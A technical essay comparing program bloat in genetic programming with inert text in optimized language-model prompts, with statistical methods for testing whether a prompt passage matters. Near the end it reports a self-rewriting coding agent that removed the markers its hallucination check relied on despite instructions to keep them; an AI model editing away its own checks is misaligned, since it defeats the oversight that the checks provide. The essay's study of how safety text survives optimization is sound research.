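Double tournament selects parents in two rounds. Small groups of programs compete on fitness, and the winners then compete on length (or the other way round). The length round is usually between two programs, and the shorter one wins with probability D/2, where D is a setting between 1 and 2. At D = 1 length has no influence, and at D = 2 the shorter program always wins. If the fitness round produces the twenty-node program with a score of 3 and the ten-node program with a score of 2, then at D = 1.4 the ten-node program becomes the parent 70% of the time despite its lower score. Researchers class the method as non-parametric because it doesn't combine size and fitness in a formula, although someone still has to choose D.

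Riccardo Poli's Tarpeian method, from 2003, randomly picks some of the longer-than-average programs before each round of scoring and gives them the worst possible fitness, so they can't become parents. The system never runs these programs, which makes evolution faster.

In the example population, two programs are longer than the mean of 12.5. If each has a 50% chance of being assigned the worst fitness, the expected mean length of the next generation, averaged over the four possible outcomes, is about 11.97 instead of 14.375, a slight decline rather than growth. But the method also has a 50% chance of discarding the best program in the population without evaluating it. Nor does it cap program length, since programs shorter than average are never penalized and the average can rise. Its effect on accuracy is also unpredictable. It has helped evolved programs handle new data on some regression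 problems and made them worse on others.

### Comparing the methods

No method of limiting program size has worked best on every problem. Luke and Panait's *Fighting Bloat with Nonparametric Parsimony Pressure* tested two tournament methods, both against Koza's depth limit and combined with it. The tournaments kept programs small, and the best program of each run still performed well. Luke and Panait's *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming* (2006) combined each of nine methods with a depth limit and tested them on four problems. Combining a depth limit with a method that penalizes size was generally more effective than using either alone, but the best method varied with the problem.

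Naik and Dabhi later ran a smaller comparison of the Tarpeian method, double tournament and the two kinds of bucketing on rediscovering six known formulas from data. Each setting had 40 runs of 50 generations, with 1,000 programs and a depth limit of 17. They judged a method successful if it made trees smaller while maintaining fitness. They concluded that the Tarpeian method did well on every problem when it penalized 40% or 50% of the longer programs, and that direct bucketing was the least convincing. Combining the Tarpeian method with double tournament worked better than double tournament alone.

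Their own figures are less favourable to the Tarpeian method than that. For two problems they give results with its strength set to zero, which leaves only the depth limit. On a cubic formula with constants, the average tree shrank from 91.9 nodes at zero strength to 88.1 at 40%. On a formula with two variables, it grew from 17.3 nodes to 19.4 at 50%, and average fitness fell from 0.169 to 0.132. The method looks better against the other methods on a formula with five variables, where trees averaged 13.7 nodes, compared with 33 to 35 under direct bucketing, and average fitness was about 4% lower. On a sixth-degree polynomial it again gave the smallest trees, but with roughly a quarter of the average fitness. Some of that loss may come from counting the programs that the method had deliberately given the worst score. The Tarpeian figures for another problem are identical to those for the first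 problem, which looks like a copying error.

Shorter programs also aren't always readable. In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) work on rules for factory scheduling, such as those that decide which job a machine should take next. They write that evolved rules often still grow into deeply nested trees that people can't follow, and that strong size control can reduce the variety in a population or discard useful pieces too early. Their system uses a language model to explain the finished tree in plain English. If the tree still contains introns, the explanation may be fluent but include reasons for code that does nothing.

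### Tracing dependencies backwards

Finding the introns in a finished program is easiest when the program is a list of instructions. Markus Brameier and Wolfgang Banzhaf's method for such linear programs reads the list once from bottom to top, keeping track of which registers the output still depends on. Take this program, where x is the input and r0 holds the output:

1. r1 = x + 1
2. r2 = x * 3
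3. r1 = r1 * 2
4. r3 = r2 − r1
5. r0 = r1 + x

The scan starts with r0 as the only needed register. If a line writes to a needed register, the scan keeps the line, crosses that register off and adds whatever registers the line reads. If a line writes to any other register, the line is an intron.

| Line | Writes to | Needed at this point | Decision | Needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | r0 | r0 | keep | r1 |
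| 4 | r3 | r1 | delete | r1 |
| 3 | r1 | r1 | keep | r1 |
| 2 | r2 | r1 | delete | r1 |
| 1 | r1 | r1 | keep | none |

Lines 1, 3 and 5 remain, and they compute 2(x + 1) + x, or 3x + 2. The output doesn't depend on line 4, and only line 4 uses the result of line 2, so both lines are useless. Reading the program from the bottom up finds both in one pass.

The scan never runs the program, and what it deletes is inert for every possible input. No test set is involved, so there is no risk of an unlucky one. (Programs with branches or loops need extra rules, because a line may run only some of the time.)

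The scan misses code that runs but makes no difference. If evolution had inserted the line r1 = r1 + 0 between lines 3 and 4, the scan would keep it, because r1 is needed at that point and the new line writes to r1. The scan checks which registers a line uses and ignores the values in them. This is a serious limitation for trees, where nearly every node feeds the one above it and, as Banzhaf and Bakurov found, most of the useless code is of this kind.

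Nordin and Banzhaf argued in 1995 that genetic programming has a built-in pressure towards short, general solutions, visible only when researchers measure programs without their introns. This fits the protection theory, since crossover is less likely to disrupt a small working part. But Banzhaf and Bakurov found that the effective part of their trees also grew after the early generations, though much more slowly than the whole.

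### Simplifying by rule

Algebraic simplification deals with r1 + 0 directly. A simplifier searches the program for patterns such as a + 0, a × 1 and a − a, and replaces them with a, a and 0 respectively. For true-or-false programs, one rule would turn x AND (x OR y) into x. If every rule is valid, the shorter program gives the same answer on all inputs, including untested ones.

The simplifier can only find redundancy that its rules cover. One with rules only for zeros and ones will miss that X₁ + X₁ + X₁ on one branch is the same as 3 × X₁ on another. Some rules that hold in algebra can also fail on a computer. In algebra (a + b) − b is always a, but computers round long numbers, so in standard double-precision arithmetic (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0. Many genetic programming systems also return a fixed value when a program divides by zero, so x/x can be simplified to 1 only if that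 value is 1.

### Simplifying by comparing outputs

Numerical simplification compares what code produces rather than how it is written. It replaces a subtree with something shorter if the change barely affects the program's outputs on a set of test cases. This catches redundancy that nobody has written a rule for.

Simplifying the subtree is risky because it may affect the output on inputs outside the test cases. Suppose a program that predicts the load on a machine contains the expression max(0, x − 100), where x is a temperature, and every temperature in the data is below 100. The expression always equals 0 on this data, so the simplifier replaces it with 0. The new program matches the old one until the temperature exceeds 100. At 130, the old program would have added 30. Evolution may have put the expression there by accident, or it may be left over from something useful. The test cases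 can't show which, just as everyday questions couldn't show whether the password sentence in the privacy prompt had any effect.

Banzhaf and Bakurov's method for extracting the effective part of a tree, which they call its phenotype, works by comparing outputs:

1. It records the output of every subtree on every training example. The computer has to calculate these values anyway to score the program.
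2. It measures the distance between the outputs of each pair of subtrees and lists the pairs that count as equivalent. For exact simplification, the distance must be zero after rounding to five decimal places.
3. It takes the largest subtree on the list and replaces it with the smallest equivalent one.
4. It crosses the replaced subtree off the list, along with everything inside it, and repeats step 3 until the list is empty.

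Starting with the largest subtree saves work. In one example, a large subtree contains 0 × 3 × X₁, but the subtree as a whole gives the same output as the single input X₀. The method replaces the whole subtree with X₀, so it doesn't have to simplify the expression inside separately. It can also match equivalent subtrees on different branches, such as 3 × X₁ and X₁ + X₁ + X₁.

However, the method can only use replacements that already appear in the tree. If 3 × X₁ isn't in the program, it can't be substituted, so the result may not be the shortest equivalent program. The number of comparisons also rises with the square of the tree's size, and a tree of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs of subtrees. Banzhaf and Bakurov say they are working on efficiency.

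Exact simplification shrank the average tree by a factor of two to three on five regression problems. Outputs stayed the same apart from rounding errors, which affected about 1% of cases. An approximate version, which tolerates small differences, cut the average length by a factor of 10 to 20.

The larger reduction doesn't mean that 90% or 95% of the code was inert, because the approximate method sets its tolerance at a percentile of the distances within each tree. At the 20% setting, at least a fifth of all pairs count as equivalent, even in a tree with no redundancy. The effect on the best programs was severe. In one of the best trees for a problem about concrete, exact simplification and the mildest approximation both removed a subtree multiplied by zero, but the three rougher settings reduced the whole program to a single node, which is of little use for prediction. Rough simplification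 still improved the population's average score on both training and new data, perhaps because it moderates the extreme predictions of poor programs. The average is therefore a bad guide to how simplification affects the program someone wants to use.

Even the exact version is exact only on the training examples. The concrete problem has 103 examples, about 72 of which are used for training. If a piece of code matters for one input in a hundred, the chance that it matters for none of 72 randomly drawn examples is 0.99⁷², or about 48%. On the largest of the five problems, which has around 700 training examples, the chance is below 0.1%. The same procedure can therefore be nearly safe on one problem and risky on another, even though the shortened programs look equally clean.

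### What the methods need from a program

The backward scan works because each instruction names the registers it reads and the one it writes. These names form a complete dependency graph, which shows which instructions can affect which others. Prose has no such graph, and a language model can draw on every sentence of its prompt for each word it produces, so two sentences that seem unrelated may interact. In GEPA's adversarial prompt, trivia about honey and dolphins changed how a model handled a formatting instruction.

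Algebraic rules need exact semantics. A computer always evaluates a + 0 the same way, so a proof about it holds for all inputs. "Do not reveal names" and "never include anyone's name" mean much the same to a person, but no rule guarantees that a model will behave the same when given one of them as when given both. The repetition might be redundant, or it might make the model comply.

Comparing outputs requires cheap, deterministic runs, in which the same program and input always give the same result. A six-multiplexer has only 64 possible inputs, so one run on each is enough to compare two subtrees completely. A model may answer the same request differently each time, the possible requests are endless, and every rollout costs money. Unlike a subtree, a sentence in a prompt also has no output of its own, so the only way to measure its effect is to run the model with and without it and look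 for a difference larger than the usual variation.

A length penalty or a length-based tie-break needs only a length and a score, which any prompt optimizer can supply, but neither can identify an intron, even in a five-line program.

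## Whether optimized prompts collect inert text

Prompts tend to grow during optimization. In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on seven tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the target model. The prompts were deliberately weak at the start and grew from an average of 214 characters to 1,878. Much of that growth was useful, since average accuracy rose from 31% to 71%. But their own optimizer, ESPO, reached 75% with prompts averaging 1,004 characters, and they describe GEPA's longer results as "prompt bloat".

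GEPA's prompt for judging the sentiment of tweets warns about sarcasm, the word "but", negation, emoji and rhetorical questions, adds that "not bad" is positive, and tells the target model to double-check ambiguous cases. ESPO's prompt covers sarcasm, rhetorical questions and "not bad" in two sentences, and it scored six points higher. GEPA's prompt is probably longer than it needs to be, but the comparison can't show which of its sentences are inert, because the two prompts differ throughout. Theories of bloat in genetic programming help here, since some of the causes they describe also apply to prose.

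### Long equivalents and hitchhiking

Far more long prompts than short ones produce any given behaviour, and the same is true of programs. A writer can repeat a rule, split it in two or add an example, often without changing the target model's behaviour.

Liu and colleagues also ran GEPA with a limit on prompt length. The prompts were 38% shorter and average accuracy stayed at 71%, which suggests that much of the usual text doesn't improve the score. But accuracy fell from 44.0% to 39.8% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. Each figure comes from a single run on 500 test questions, so the drop could be due to chance.

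Long versions are easy to find because there are so many of them, and hitchhiking gives a reason why a search would settle on them. Suppose a ten-sentence prompt passes 60% of its tests. The optimizer model adds five sentences, one of which raises the pass rate to 70%. The acceptance test compares whole prompts, so all five stay. After four rewrites like this, the pass rate is 100% and the prompt has thirty sentences, sixteen of which were kept only because they were added alongside useful ones. Length and score have risen together, which is the condition for growth in the growth equation. In genetic programming, it was unclear why hitchhiking code should keep getting bigger, but an optimizer model can write several new sentences each time.

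Inert text can also stay because attempts to remove it do damage elsewhere. In *What Survives Self-Evolution*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked hidden ownership marks through automatic rewrites of agent harnesses, the prompts and tool code around a model. Their agent played a text game about finding objects in a house, and its tool file contained two tables. One listed the likely places for each kind of object and raised the success rate by 4.6 points. The other set the order in which to visit numbered drawers and shelves and had no measurable value.

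When GEPA scored each rewrite on ten games, it accepted 27 of 65 proposals that kept the valueless table and only 2 of 19 that dropped it. This is probably because proposals that deleted things often had other faults, as 18 of 31 deletions at this setting came with a broken file. Li and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, and it concerns code. A prompt can't crash, but a rewrite that drops an inert rule might also garble the output format, which would lower the score and lead GEPA to reject the rewrite and keep the rule.

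### Protection from crossover

Padding protects an evolved program because crossover picks its cut points at random and usually hits the padding. An optimizer model reads the whole prompt and chooses what to change, so extra sentences don't protect the useful ones in this way. Removal bias and crossover bias also depend on random cuts, and removal bias depends on the shape of program trees as well. None of these three causes has an obvious counterpart in a prompt that a language model revises.

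GEPA's optional crossover, called merging, can lower test scores. Using results from Agrawal and colleagues, *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) calculates that merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average test score by 1.14 points but lowered Qwen3 8B's by 2.45. However, merging exchanges whole prompts, so padding inside a prompt doesn't affect where the cut falls. The protection theory would apply to an optimizer that spliced two prompts at random points.

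Repetition might also protect a rule from being lost in rewriting. If a careless rewrite has a 10% chance of dropping any given sentence, a rule stated in three places has only a 0.1% chance of disappearing, assuming the losses are independent. Repetitive prompts would then pass on their behaviour more reliably, much as McPhee and Miller's replication accuracy theory proposes for programs. This is speculation. GEPA's privacy prompt states its requirement for an explanation in three places, but the optimizer model may just have been repetitive.

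### Optimizer models that mostly add

The growth equation leaves out changes in size between parent and offspring, because under standard crossover they average out to zero. Language models have no such balance, so the full form of Price's theorem applies, with a second term for those changes:

expected change in mean length = Cov(length, fitness) / mean fitness + average change in length per rewrite

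where the average in the second term counts each parent in proportion to its offspring. If an optimizer model adds 30 words per rewrite on average, prompts grow by 30 words a generation even when longer prompts are no fitter than short ones.

Language models seem inclined to add rather than remove. In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) gave several models small problems that they could solve by doing either. To turn "abb" into a palindrome, for example, a model can add a letter to get "abba" or remove one to get "bb". GPT-3.5 Turbo added a letter in 99.5% of its correct answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so every time. In the task closest to prompt revision, Mistral 7B made summaries longer in 59% to 75% of cases when asked to improve them. The tendency isn't universal. When asked to equalize the heights of two Lego towers, one with five bricks and one with four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet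 always added a brick, while Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98% of the time. These models are now old, and none of the tasks involved optimizing a prompt.

An optimizer's design can strengthen this tendency. GEPA instructs the optimizer model to include every niche fact about the task and shows it only a few examples at a time. Liu and colleagues calculate that an optimizer shown three errors per round needs about 15 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing every kind of systematic failure. Until then, it may write separate rules for several symptoms of the same problem. They also blame GEPA's reliance on one method of producing revisions and its unreliable selection. Their experiment to separate these causes used only the tweet task, and most of the differences were small enough to be noise.

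Optimizer models also differ in what they remove. Li and colleagues switched selection off and had different models rewrite the same files. Llama 3.3 70B copied the table of likely places almost word for word. GPT-6 Luna cut it down to the rows it apparently classed as useful. Qwen3.6 tended to either keep the whole table or delete it, and it deleted the table more often when numbers replaced the place names. It described the table as hard-coded or static when giving its reasons for 60% to 83% of the deletions. When Li and colleagues added a comment that accurately explained where the numbered table came from, losses fell from 52.5% to 23.3%. An unrelated comment of the same length made no detectable difference.

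That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes an optimizer model will remove inert text from its own prompts. If models remove what looks arbitrary, they are likely to keep a fluent, sensible rule that has no effect.

### Acceptance on small batches

Inert text can also get in by chance, because by default a rewrite only has to outscore its parent prompt on a batch of three examples. Suppose the parent has a 60% chance of passing each example, and all results are independent. The table shows how often GEPA would accept a rewrite, depending on the rewrite's true pass rate and the batch size.

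| True pass rate of the rewrite | 3 tests | 10 tests | 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (harmful) | 25% | 25% | 18% |
| 60% (no effect) | 34% | 41% | 45% |
| 70% (helpful) | 44% | 60% | 75% |

With a batch of three tests, a rewrite that has no effect is accepted about a third of the time, not much less often than one that adds ten points. With larger batches, improvements are accepted more often and, eventually, harmful rewrites less often. But inert rewrites are also accepted more often, because ties become rarer, and their acceptance rate approaches one half as the batch grows.

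Real target models are more consistent than the calculation above assumes. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found that a rewrite changed the result on very roughly 3% to 20% of test items, compared with the 48% implied above. If 20% of results change, an inert rewrite would pass a batch of three about 22% of the time. If no results in the batch change, the scores tie and GEPA rejects the rewrite.

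Li and colleagues' experiments fit the general picture. With three games per decision, accepted rewrites lost the tracked content 29 times, close to the 30 or so losses predicted from the optimizer models' habits alone, so selection had barely any effect. With ten games, losses fell to about a seventh of the predicted number, but GEPA also accepted nearly twice as many edits to the tool file as it did with three.

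Hu and Tang mainly study how far such scores exaggerate progress. When they ran GEPA with 16 validation items on TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, the validation score rose by 38.8 points, but the gain on 600 unseen questions was 19.2. A longer run with 16 items collected 91 candidate prompts, compared with 9 in a run with 256 items and the same budget. The extra candidates didn't improve results on TREC, where the gains on unseen questions were 18.5 and 19.0 points. Most of the extra candidates therefore did little for the final prompt, although many of the 91 were probably on side branches, and Hu and Tang didn't examine individual sentences.

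They compare the process to nearly neutral mutations in genetics, which can spread by chance when selection is too weak to remove them. Such mutations can be slightly harmful, and harmful rewrites were common in their experiments. In separate loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first one helped, and the average effect was negative in every setting. So a noisy test may let mildly bad advice accumulate in a prompt along with inert text. A lucky high score may also slow this buildup, because later rewrites, good or useless, have trouble beating it on the same items.

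Even a weak acceptance test seems better than none. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) reports that without a test, changes accumulated and prompts ended up worse than their best earlier versions.

### Growth after the score levels off

If optimizer models tend to add text whether or not it helps, prompts should keep growing after they stop improving. Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) tracked both length and score in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*. Their optimizer model tests the current prompt on the entire optimization set instead of three examples. It receives a report that groups the failures by type, plus the reports from earlier rounds, and revises the prompt. The next round starts from that revision whether or not it scored better. The method selects a prompt only after the last round, choosing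 the version that scored best on a separate development set.

The target model was GPT-4.1, and the experiment covered three tasks:

- On HotpotQA, the development score made its largest gain early and then stayed fairly stable, while the prompt continued to grow.
- On LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics problems, the score improved overall but went up and down a good deal. Later and longer prompts didn't always beat earlier, shorter ones.
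- On Formula, which consists of financial calculations, the score jumped after the first few revisions and then mostly levelled off. Again the prompt kept growing.

The optimizer model had instructions to prefer "revising, merging, deleting, or reorganizing existing instructions" over adding broad new rules, and to avoid redundancy, but the prompts still grew. Since the loop has no acceptance test, neither hitchhiking nor lucky batches can explain this growth. It seems to come from the rewriting itself, which corresponds to the second term of Price's theorem.

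Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suspect that the later edits added redundancy or rules that fit the training questions too closely. The selected HotpotQA prompt supports the suspicion of redundancy. The original prompt has three short instructions. The optimized version includes the instruction to give the shortest possible answer in three places: its rules for extracting text, its final checklist and its description of the output.

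Langdon could check all 64 possible inputs to show that the late growth of his multiplexer programs was almost entirely useless. A plateau in a development score is weaker evidence that late additions are inert. The score may stay flat because one new sentence fixes six questions while another breaks six that used to be right, and both sentences are then functional. A new rule may also make an old one redundant, in which case the older passage is the inert text.

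Small effects are also easy to miss. The HotpotQA development set has 300 questions, so a score of around 68% has a standard error of about 2.7 points, while a sentence that corrects three answers raises the score by only one point.

The task score may also not measure everything the new text does. In these experiments the target model had to state its confidence in each answer, and the optimizer model had a secondary goal of making that confidence more accurate. The selected HotpotQA prompt gives detailed instructions for this, such as stating a confidence of 0.85 when exactly one clear passage supports the answer. The growth curves plot only the task score, so text that made confidence more accurate would look inert. With GPT-5 as the optimizer model, confidence became more accurate on the HotpotQA test set, where the Brier score (the average squared error of the stated confidence) fell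 from 0.438 to 0.241.

### Unreadable prompts from token search

Token search usually fixes a prompt's length in advance, so the prompt can't grow. It can still contain inert tokens, because the search must fill every slot. Two studies seem at first to disagree about how common inert tokens are.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for gibberish prompts that make a model behave as an ordinary prompt does. They collected 100 texts that the model wrote in response to the ordinary prompt, then looked for tokens that made those texts as probable as possible. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". They measured the similarity of two prompts by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

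KL(p, q) = average of [log P(d | p) − log P(d | q)]

where d stands for texts the model writes after prompt p, and P(d | q) is the probability of the same text after prompt q. The divergence is zero only if the model responds to both prompts with exactly the same probabilities. The gibberish soil prompt had a divergence of 3.7 from the original. GPT-4's fluent guess at the original, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", had one of 19.4.

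To find out whether the strange tokens mattered, Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker that stands for an unknown word. The replacements generally disturbed optimized prompts more than natural ones, although the team had expected only a few important tokens among many that had no effect. In the Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2 models, almost every token of the optimized prompts had some effect.

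Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used deletion instead. They had a model continue fragments of Wikipedia text, then searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. They found 208 such prompts for Pythia-6.9B. They then removed one token at a time, keeping each deletion that left the continuation unchanged, until no more tokens could be removed. This shortened 73.2% of the optimized prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average, so about a fifth of all the tokens in the optimized prompts were removable. The Wikipedia fragments lost 61% of their tokens.

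Both studies found more inert tokens in natural text than in optimized prompts. They differ on whether optimized prompts contain many, mostly because they use different methods. Checking whether the continuation stays exactly the same is a coarse test when the model always picks the most probable next token. Suppose removing a token lowers the probability of the most probable next word from 70% to 55%, with a single alternative making up the rest. The model still picks the same word, so the deletion test counts the token as removable. The KL divergence is about 0.05, so by that measure the token has an effect.

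Replacing a token with an unknown-word marker can also disrupt the prompt, because the marker itself is unusual there. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens as substitutes in the shortened prompts, and 76.4% of the remaining tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. A test with only one replacement would miss most of these tokens. The natural texts also differed. Melamed and colleagues used instructions, many of them short, while the Wikipedia fragments averaged 39 tokens and had to produce only about eight tokens of continuation. A ten-token prompt that does the same job has less room for inert tokens.

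The choice of measure matters a great deal for a safety instruction. Removing a sentence could raise the chance of a harmful reply from one in a thousand to one in a hundred without changing the most probable reply. A test that compares only the most probable replies would then class the sentence as inert.

Rakotonirina and colleagues sort the tokens of optimized prompts by how deleting or replacing them affects the model's continuation. *Prunable* tokens can be deleted without changing the continuation. *Fillers* are needed, but dozens or even thousands of unrelated tokens would work in their place. *Key* tokens have only a few workable substitutes, usually with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The model continues directly from the last token, so almost any change to that token changes the continuation.

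Deleting a filler changes the output, so it counts as functional text even though its meaning is irrelevant. It resembles the leaf y in the program x AND (x OR y), which must hold some expression but can hold any. Rakotonirina and colleagues studied only single tokens, but if whole sentences can also act as fillers, a deletion test would correctly show that such a sentence has an effect, and a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model follows its meaning.

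The share of optimized prompts that could be shortened also varied widely between models. It was 86% for Pythia-12B but only 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct, which is the only one of the six models trained to follow instructions and so the closest to the assistants that safety prompts are for.

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* deletes each token and uses the KL measure to score how much the model's behaviour changes. One token usually has a far larger effect than the rest, and most have little effect. In the gibberish twin of a sentence from a children's story, the final full stop scored 16.23, followed by "Bee" at 2.75 and "dancers" at 0.74. Across the models, the most influential token was often punctuation, and nouns were prominent at every level of influence. Natural prompts showed a similar pattern. This conflicts less with the 2023 result than it seems to, because a small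 influence is not zero, and the earlier test covered only the first six positions, which leaves out the closing punctuation of any longer prompt.

Optimized prompts also contained more tokens that are rare in the training data. The paper suggests that models may have learned these tokens poorly, which could give the search a stronger signal. If so, a rare token may be in a prompt because it pushes the model's output in a useful direction rather than because of its meaning.

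Inert text is common in ordinary prompts too. According to *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025), pruning clear demonstrations until they read like gibberish can even improve performance on various tasks. People also leave inert content in the skill files they write for coding agents. Inert text therefore doesn't show that a machine wrote the prompt, and an optimizer that starts from a human draft may keep some of the draft's inert text.

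### How far the analogy holds

Optimized prompts probably collect inert text for some of the same reasons evolved programs do. There is good evidence that these prompts grow longer than they need to be to reach their scores. The evidence on how much of the excess is inert is weaker, because growth curves and comparisons between prompts don't test individual sentences.

The main difference is that prompts can grow without selection. Changing the acceptance rule may therefore limit growth less in prompts than in programs, if the optimizer model keeps adding text. Prompts are also inherited less exactly, because crossover copies an intron unchanged while GEPA's optimizer model rewrites the whole prompt each time. Li and colleagues hid a statistical watermark in the wording of a prompt, and it was gone from all 12 copies that GEPA produced. The wording of an inert rule may likewise change slightly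 with each rewrite, and one of those versions could start to affect the target model.

Hardly any of this evidence concerns safety instructions. The token studies used encyclopedia text, children's stories and general requests, and the growth curves come from question answering, mathematics and finance. The nearest case is Liu and colleagues' work on PUPA, the privacy task. GEPA's prompt had 2,518 characters and scored 58.8, while ESPO's had 765 and scored 60.0, a difference well within the variation between runs. But they scored responses by how closely their meaning matched a reference, and did not report leaks of personal details separately. Some of GEPA's 1,753 extra characters may have prevented leaks that this score doesn't measure.

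Li and colleagues offer a little evidence about safety code. With selection switched off, the models rewriting the code deleted data tables but kept licence notices and a check on commands. The study didn't test whether the notices or the check would survive a full search. Li and colleagues also mention a self-rewriting coding agent that removed the markers its hallucination check relied on, despite instructions to keep them. Optimizers can therefore remove functional safety text as well as keep inert text, and a task score that doesn't measure safety won't show the loss.

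## How to test whether a passage has any effect

Growth curves can't show which sentences of a prompt are functional. The direct way to find out is to delete a passage, run the target model again and compare the scores. The leave-one-out effect of a passage is

effect = mean score with the passage − mean score without it

where the rest of the prompt, the target model and the tasks stay the same. If a privacy prompt scores 90 with a certain sentence and 87 without it, the measured effect of the sentence is 3 points. A negative effect means that the prompt does better without the passage.

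### The cost of noise

Target models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can score 90 in one test and 88 in the next. If each rollout simply passes or fails, the number of rollouts needed for each version of the prompt is roughly

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

where p is the pass rate and δ the smallest change worth detecting. Setting z₁ to 1.96 means that a passage with no effect will appear to have one in 5% of tests (the 5% significance level). Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size δ (80% power). Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, use the same formula, solved for δ, in a study of how models apply rules.

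Detecting a fall of 3 points from about 90% requires 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 2.8² / 0.03², or roughly 1,570, rollouts with the passage and as many without it. Allowing for the slightly higher variance at 87% raises the figure to about 1,770. Halving δ quadruples the number, and violations that are already rare need even larger samples.

Testing every sentence of a forty-sentence prompt this way would take about 64,000 rollouts, roughly 26 times as many as GEPA's full search on PUPA. A test with 111 examples, the size of PUPA's validation set, is practical but would reliably detect only drops of about 11 points or more. Even if none of the forty sentences were functional, forty tests at the 5% level would flag two of them on average.

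Running both versions on the same tasks and comparing results task by task can reduce the number of rollouts needed, because hard tasks are hard for both versions. The reduction depends on how often the deletion changes a result. Detecting a 3-point fall takes about 430 rollouts per version if the deletion changes 5% of results, but about 1,740 if it changes 20%, in which case comparing task by task gives no reduction. Hu and Tang's findings for whole rewrites suggest that both cases are realistic.

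### Showing that an effect is negligible

Suppose 100 of 111 replies pass with a sentence and 97 of 111 pass without it. The measured effect is 2.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that the data leave plausible) runs from about −5.6 to 11.0. The difference isn't statistically significant, but deleting the sentence could still lower the pass rate by 11 points. In a small enough test, almost no sentence will have a statistically significant effect, so a non-significant result alone doesn't show that a sentence is inert.

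An equivalence test assumes that a passage has an effect that matters unless the data show otherwise. The tester first states a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, and calls the passage inert only if the whole confidence interval lies inside it. With a margin of ±3 points, the 111-example test is inconclusive because its interval extends far beyond the margin on both sides. With the same margin and a pass rate of 90%, the tester needs about 2,100 rollouts per version for an 80% chance of showing that a sentence with no effect is inert. If only a fall in the pass rate would matter, a one-sided test needs about 1,570.

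The margin is a judgement about harm and can't be derived statistically. A difference of three percentage points may be trivial when sorting tweets, but in a privacy prompt it could mean 30 more leaks in every thousand requests.

### When one sentence covers for another

Deleting sentences one at a time can fail even with unlimited rollouts. Suppose a prompt contains both "Do not reveal names" and "Never include anyone's name", and either is enough to stop the target model from revealing names. In the table, a score of 1 means the model keeps names private and 0 means it doesn't. The last column covers a different pair of sentences that work only together, such as a definition and a rule that uses it.

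| Sentences in the prompt | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

If sentences A and B are each enough to produce a behaviour, deleting either one alone leaves the score at 1. Both have a leave-one-out effect of zero, yet deleting both breaks the behaviour. *ODRA* (2026), which presents a system that generates practice therapy sessions, reports negligible drops on its behavioural measures when general rules, prohibitions, calibration rules and examples were removed from a prompt one component at a time. This doesn't show that all four can be removed together.

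The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a team, handles redundancy better. It adds the sentences to an empty prompt one by one, records how much the score rises when each arrives, and averages over every possible order:

value of sentence i = average over all orders of [V(S with i) − V(S)]

where S is the set of sentences already in the prompt when i arrives, and V is the score. Two sentences have two orders. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B comes first, B gets the whole point. Each sentence therefore has a value of one half. Three interchangeable copies would get a third each.

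Two sentences each have a Shapley value of one half when either is enough, but also when both are needed, because whichever is added second then raises the score from 0 to 1. A reviewer therefore can't use Shapley values alone to decide what to delete. Leave-one-out effects distinguish the two cases, since they are 0 when either sentence is enough and 1 when both are needed. A reviewer who has both measures knows that one of the interchangeable sentences can be deleted. With more sentences, the reviewer has to search over sets of passages to find which combinations are safe to delete.

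Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for a long prompt, because forty sentences have about 1.1 trillion subsets. In *What Is a Skill Worth?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead estimate them from a random sample of orderings of the parts. They study skills, which are instruction files for AI agents that may also include examples and scripts. Even a modest sample requires many runs. They calculate that testing a skill with 50 parts on 40 tasks, with ten orderings and two ways of removing a part, takes 40,800 rollouts.

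SkillSV reduces the number of rollouts by using a small batch of tasks for each order and skipping the rest of the order once the partial skill scores about as well as the whole. With eight tasks per batch and a typical amount of skipping, the paper's formula gives about 1,860 rollouts. But each part's value is then estimated from at most 80 pairs of rollouts for each way of removing it, which is too few to detect an effect of 3 points.

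SkillSV also never tests a part without the parts it depends on. If a rule refers to a script, deleting only the script measures how the agent handles a broken document. The same problem arises in prose when someone deletes a format but keeps the instruction to "use the format above."

### Keeping length and position the same

Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it closer to the start. Either change could affect the target model, so the leave-one-out effect may not come from the passage's content alone. Replacing the passage with a neutral one of equal length keeps the prompt's length and the position of the remaining text fixed.

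Li, Liu and colleagues use both deletion and neutral padding, and comparing the two separates the effect of a passage's content from the effect of its length. Suppose a prompt scores 90 as written, 86 when padding replaces a passage, and 89 when the passage is deleted. The content adds 4 points, but the space it takes up removes 3, so deleting the passage lowers the score by only 1. A shorter wording might keep most of the 4 points while losing fewer to length.

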